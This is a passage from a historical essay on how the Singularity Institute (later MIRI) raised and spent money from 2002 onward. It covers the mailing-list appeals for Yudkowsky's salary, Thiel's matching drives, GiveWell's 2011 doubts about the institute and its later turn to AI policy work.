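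The $35,000 figure may not be reliable. No announcement of the result by the institute has turned up, and Timelines has no entry for the challenge. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) repeats the figure without a citation, so it isn't independent evidence. The 2005 version is also a flattering history. It describes 2002 as the institute's best year yet, with funding doubling every year, but leaves out that Brian and Sabine Atkins stopped paying for the Fellowship that November. Reinhart found a grant to Yudkowsky in the institute's tax return for 2004, but the institute could have paid him that year even if the challenge had failed.

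Still, the figure is probably close, because the article gives a specific amount and appeared only about a year after the drive, when several people at the institute could have corrected it. If it is right, the challenge raised slightly more than the $32,000 Yudkowsky had asked for in 2002, and the institute could pay for a full year of his work without the Atkinses.

The reason the drive succeeded is less clear. The institute had just reached a much larger audience with AsimovLaws.com, a website about the flaws in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. Emerson had used the bulletin to recruit designers and writers for it. The site opened on 14 July, two days before the release of the film *I, Robot*, and the technology news site Slashdot linked to it. Some of its visitors may have become donors, although Evans's $7,000 that spring shows that a single existing supporter could also contribute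 a lot.

### "Donate Today and Tomorrow"

In October, at about the time the challenge ended, SL4's readers were discussing a message headed "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow". The message is missing, along with its author's name, the amount requested and the arguments. The title suggests an appeal for continuing support. In the one surviving reply, from 22 October, the writer returns to the dispute about credentials that had followed the 2002 appeal.

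Someone in the thread had apparently suggested that Yudkowsky seek support through academic publishing or a university post. Robin Lee Powell objected that Yudkowsky could not put "Ph.D." after his name, which "pretty much rules out this avenue". Jeff Medina (2004), in *Re: SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*, strongly disagreed. He said that many respected journals and conferences use blind review, which hides the author's identity from referees, and that the others do not reject good work merely because its author has no doctorate.

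Medina thought that universities hiring researchers also cared more about a record of good research than about a degree. He cited the physicist Freeman Dyson, who became a professor without a doctorate. Dyson is an extreme case, since he had done famous work in quantum physics in his twenties. The advice about journals was more practical, because Yudkowsky could have followed it from home. A paper that passed blind review would have given donors an expert opinion that didn't depend on his reputation.

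Medina asked why Yudkowsky shouldn't get a doctorate if the lack of one did turn out to be a problem. Doctoral students receive living stipends, so he might be better placed to do his research as a student than as the institute's Fellow. If he disliked the two years of courses in an American programme, he could go abroad, where many doctorates consist entirely of research. Some universities, including the University of Technology in Sydney, even award doctorates for earlier publications, which the candidate submits as a portfolio with a paper explaining what it contributes to the field.

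This was a better argument than Finney's in 2002. Yudkowsky had replied to Finney that a doctorate was "not worth four or eight years", treating those years as time away from work on Friendly AI. If he could have written his thesis on Friendly AI, he would have lost much less time, and a university would have paid the salary that Emerson was asking SL4's readers to fund.

Medina did not discuss some of the obstacles. Yudkowsky had no undergraduate degree, which doctoral programmes normally require, and he would have needed a supervisor willing to accept the subject. A doctorate by publication would also have been difficult, because the book that was to include "Levels of Organization" had still not appeared in November 2005. Medina was also answering Powell's objection, whereas Yudkowsky had doubted that a doctorate would change anyone's mind. No reply from Yudkowsky has turned up in the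 thread.

### Appeals from the staff

In 2002 Yudkowsky had asked for the money himself and then spent days debating with the people who answered. Emerson's bulletin put the request for his salary among news of volunteers, events and website changes, with directions for pledging by email or telephone. Emerson wrote that smarter minds would find it much easier to treat diseases such as Alzheimer's and AIDS, and he called the institute a rare opportunity for "rational philanthropy". He left out the calculations of lives saved per dollar that Yudkowsky had used on the Extropians list.

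The institute also began to rely on other people's credentials, much as Paatsch had recommended in 2002. In the bulletin, Sandberg, who had once warned Yudkowsky about working alone, called the institute's research "a bold attempt" to explore the limits of intelligence, a problem that the mathematician Steve Smale had set for the coming century. On 14 October 2004 the institute announced an advisory board, with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute as its first members. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil joined later that year. Donors could now see that respected people were willing to be publicly associated with the institute, though not whether the Friendliness theory was making progress.

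Michael Roy Ames, a volunteer, set up a Canadian branch in 2004 so that donors there could claim tax relief, and in December the institute started a quarterly newsletter. In August 2005, Emerson promised an advance signed copy of Kurzweil's new book to every SL4 reader who gave $200 or more (Emerson 2005, *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*).

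## What the money paid for and what the institute became

The Singularity Institute ended 2004 with $32,445.76, according to its tax return. In 2002, Yudkowsky had asked for about $32,000 a year, so after two years of appeals the institute had enough to fund roughly a year of his work.

### The accounts for 2002 to 2004

In those years the institute filed Form 990-EZ, the short annual return for small US nonprofits. Reinhart worked from these returns in 2011, but he put the yearly income, spending and grants in charts and gave no totals in his text for 2002, 2003 or 2004. He did write that the institute took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008. Unless it began 2002 in debt, its surpluses from 2002 to 2004 came to no more than about $32,000.

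The balance also fits the report that the 2004 challenge raised $35,000. Yudkowsky's old stipend would have used $12,000 of that from July to December, leaving $23,000. The other $9,000 or so could have come from earlier gifts. This is weak support, since the balance could have built up in other ways.

All the grants the institute made in these three years went to Yudkowsky. Reinhart's earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), quotes the grants' stated purpose as work "of unique relevance and value" to the Singularity, AI or Friendly AI. That wording let Yudkowsky work on almost anything he thought important.

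The 2005 Wikipedia article's claim that funding had doubled every year up to 2002 is harder to test. Reinhart had no figures for 2000 or 2001, the years needed to check it, although MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a return for each. Even if the claim is true, it may not mean much, because the institute opened in late July 2000 and an unchanged monthly income would have more than doubled that year's five-month total in 2001. Doubling probably didn't continue after 2002, since Reinhart describes donations as growing steadily, with a marked increase only from 2006.

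### What Yudkowsky produced

The institute's best-known early projects all began before the November 2002 appeal, while the Atkinses were still paying for the Fellowship. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design features an AI would need to be benevolent. It also analyses how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's, and which of those differences its designers could control.

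Flare was a programming language meant for writing such an AI. Its development began under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin, and the institute dropped it in 2003.

"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" was the most ambitious of the three. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky wrote that everyone had been waiting for science to "cough up a general theory of intelligence" and that the paper was the institute's attempt at one. It treats intelligence as a system of interdependent, specialised parts and divides thinking into levels.

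Donors who answered the later appeals paid for the work that followed. Timelines lists "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning" (2003), which teaches the rule for revising a probability given new evidence; "Collective Volition" (2004); "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" (January 2005); and chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. These works are about reasoning, the dangers of AI and the goals an AI should have, and none of them is a design for a seed AI.

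Yudkowsky soon abandoned the earlier theory. In a note on his website that seems to date from about 2006, he called everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He no longer thought "Levels of Organization" was useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still considered it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. That was the subject of the journal paper he had been reluctant to write in 2002.

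Yudkowsky had suggested that donors study "Levels of Organization", but they could have learned little by doing so. Someone who found the paper convincing in 2002 and gave for that reason was backing a theory that Yudkowsky would drop within about four years. This doesn't show that the money was wasted, because researchers often discard their early theories.

The institute never built the seed AI. In May 2004 Emerson told SL4 that the design was "close to completion". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke with the staff in February 2011 and published his notes. The staff told him they were still trying to lay the basic groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI. They thought the project itself might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team.

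### Silicon Valley and Peter Thiel

On 2 February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. The drive ran until 19 February 2006 and reached the $100,000 limit, ten times the matching money Emerson had sought in 2004.

Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers that February, and in May the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford that became annual. In 2007 he gave $125,000, enough to pay Yudkowsky's old stipend for more than five years. According to Reinhart, two other donors, Brian Cartmell and Robert F. Zahra Jr, gave a combined $198,000 that year.

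Whether the move brought in Thiel is uncertain. In a later argument under *SIAI Fundraising*, one commenter suspected that the institute would never have won his support from Atlanta, because donors like to meet the people they fund. Another replied that Thiel could use the internet and afford to fly. The timing favours the first commenter, since Thiel made his offer within eleven months of the move, after the institute had spent more than four years in Georgia without any known donor on his scale. But Emerson was good at fundraising and had been running it for less than two years, so his work may also explain the offer.

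The earlier donors had helped Yudkowsky remain a full-time researcher until Thiel arrived. The institute went on paying him after the Atkinses stopped, and he had expected that without that money he would eventually need a job. The list appeals contributed to this support, but how much is unclear, because nobody knows which gifts they prompted or how long his savings would have lasted.

The appeals contributed little to what the institute did with the later money. Thiel and other large donors paid for staff, the Summit and, from 2009, visiting fellows. Thiel might also have supported Yudkowsky if he had spent 2004 working as a programmer and writing in the evenings, although by Yudkowsky's account there would have been much less to support.

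Edwin Evans gave $7,000 in the spring of 2004. An Edwin Evans also backed the 2010–2011 matching drive with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He was almost certainly the same man, since he also sponsored a match alongside Joachim, another 2004 donor. MIRI describes Evans as a co-founder of Linc Global and lists him among the donors who have given at least $500,000.

His later gifts may have been worth more to the institute than everything it raised from the lists in 2004. But Emerson's bulletin cannot have prompted the first $7,000, because it thanked him for money he had already given. An earlier appeal may have reached him, but no known record shows how he found the institute.

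Reinhart had expected the institute to depend on many small donations. After reading the returns, he wrote that he "must have been out to lunch", because Thiel and a few others supplied most of the money. Emerson had tried to sign up monthly donors, but the institute grew by finding several people who could each give large sums, as the Atkinses had.

### A larger budget and a higher salary

By February 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. According to Karnofsky's notes, it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky's salary was $80,000, more than three times his old stipend.

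Some readers thought this was too much. One commenter on Reinhart's draft argued that Yudkowsky could not ask others to give up income for the survival of humanity while living comfortably in one of the most expensive places in the world. Yudkowsky had explained there that his salary roughly covered his spending on housing and healthy food for two, and that he was not saving for retirement. When another reader, a small donor, asked whether the institute was supporting Yudkowsky's girlfriend, Yudkowsky replied that he could spend his salary as he wished.

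If Yudkowsky had gone back to $24,000 a year, the institute would have saved $56,000 a year, enough to hire about one and a half more researchers at Anna Salamon's $36,000 salary. But a lack of money no longer seems to have limited the institute. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would let it do substantially more, the staff said they had no immediate plans that required it, though they wanted a slight surplus in case they met someone worth hiring. In 2002 an extra $2,000 would have paid for another month of full-time work on Friendly AI, so an ordinary reader's gift probably made more difference then than in 2011.

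The institute reported the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than three times what the 2004 challenge is said to have raised. An intern, Amy Willey, discovered the theft that November, and the institute later made her its chief operating officer. By 2012 it had won judgments against two former workers but had recovered only several thousand dollars. After the theft, the board began reviewing bank transactions at its monthly meetings.

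### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky had first written about the institute in June 2010, after several people asked GiveWell what a donation to it was worth. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he said he knew only what he had read on two blogs and heard from Michael Vassar, the institute's president. By the following February he had a more definite view. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence and that building a friendly one first would do astronomical good, but he doubted that the institute's work would help bring that about.

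Karnofsky's main reason was that he saw no impressive achievements, by which he meant things that many people had tried to do and few had managed. The institute had no patents or commercially viable inventions, and its publications were mostly in philosophy. Well-known experts who ought to be able to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. He thought that if the staff had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into something outsiders could recognise, and that trying would hold them accountable to "something other than your own intuitions".

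Finney, Sandberg and Rafal had given Yudkowsky much the same advice in 2002. This time the institute largely accepted it. The staff told Karnofsky that they were trying to publish in academic journals and win more prestigious affiliations, and they called his caution "a fair perspective as an outsider". They explained that they had little to show partly because they had often changed direction. They said that Flare might have become impressive, but that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem.

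The institute's staff refused one of Karnofsky's suggestions, which was to sell harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software to bring in money and prove their ability. They replied that publishing knowledge useful for building a general AI could help someone build an unfriendly one first. That worry is sensible for a real breakthrough, but they could have sold a translation program without publishing how it worked. The better objection was that working on one would have taken up their time.

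Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that he didn't need to believe in the team, because even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly a lie. The institute's staff agreed with him and said that they did not use the argument. Yudkowsky's old calculations had used small probabilities, though not infinitesimal ones. After 2011, the institute agreed that it mattered to donors whether it could improve the odds even that slightly.

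The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as able people who did endorse them. They said Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind. In the correspondence that followed, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research output. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place.

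That is a better defence of the early work than anything in the institute's own reply. "Creating Friendly AI" could alert people to the danger even if it was useless as a design. But this doesn't answer Karnofsky, since a group can be right about a problem without being suited to solving it. In May 2012 he explained on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

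### From building an AI to stopping one

The institute sold the Summit in December 2012, renamed itself MIRI in January 2013 and turned to mathematical research on Friendly AI. On its tax forms, it now stated its purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". It listed building such an AI last among its activities, to be done only "as necessary".

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began within GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. In 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to Timelines, one reason was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of "Logical Induction", a multi-author MIRI paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In this case, Medina was right when he argued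 in 2004 that good papers would win over people who didn't know Yudkowsky.

Open Philanthropy granted the institute about $14 million from 2016 to 2020. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

MIRI has since been funding itself largely from its reserves. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, shows income of $1,534,913 and spending of $6,508,701. MIRI employed 28 people during the year and spent $4.9 million on pay and benefits, about two hundred times Yudkowsky's old stipend. It ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million, enough to cover three more years of the same shortfall.

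The return describes two programmes. One researches the technical side of AI regulation, including how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreement on AI development. The other explains the risk of human extinction from AI to policymakers and the public. In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. The team that worked on the mathematical foundations, whose work was the closest successor to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI theory, left the following month.
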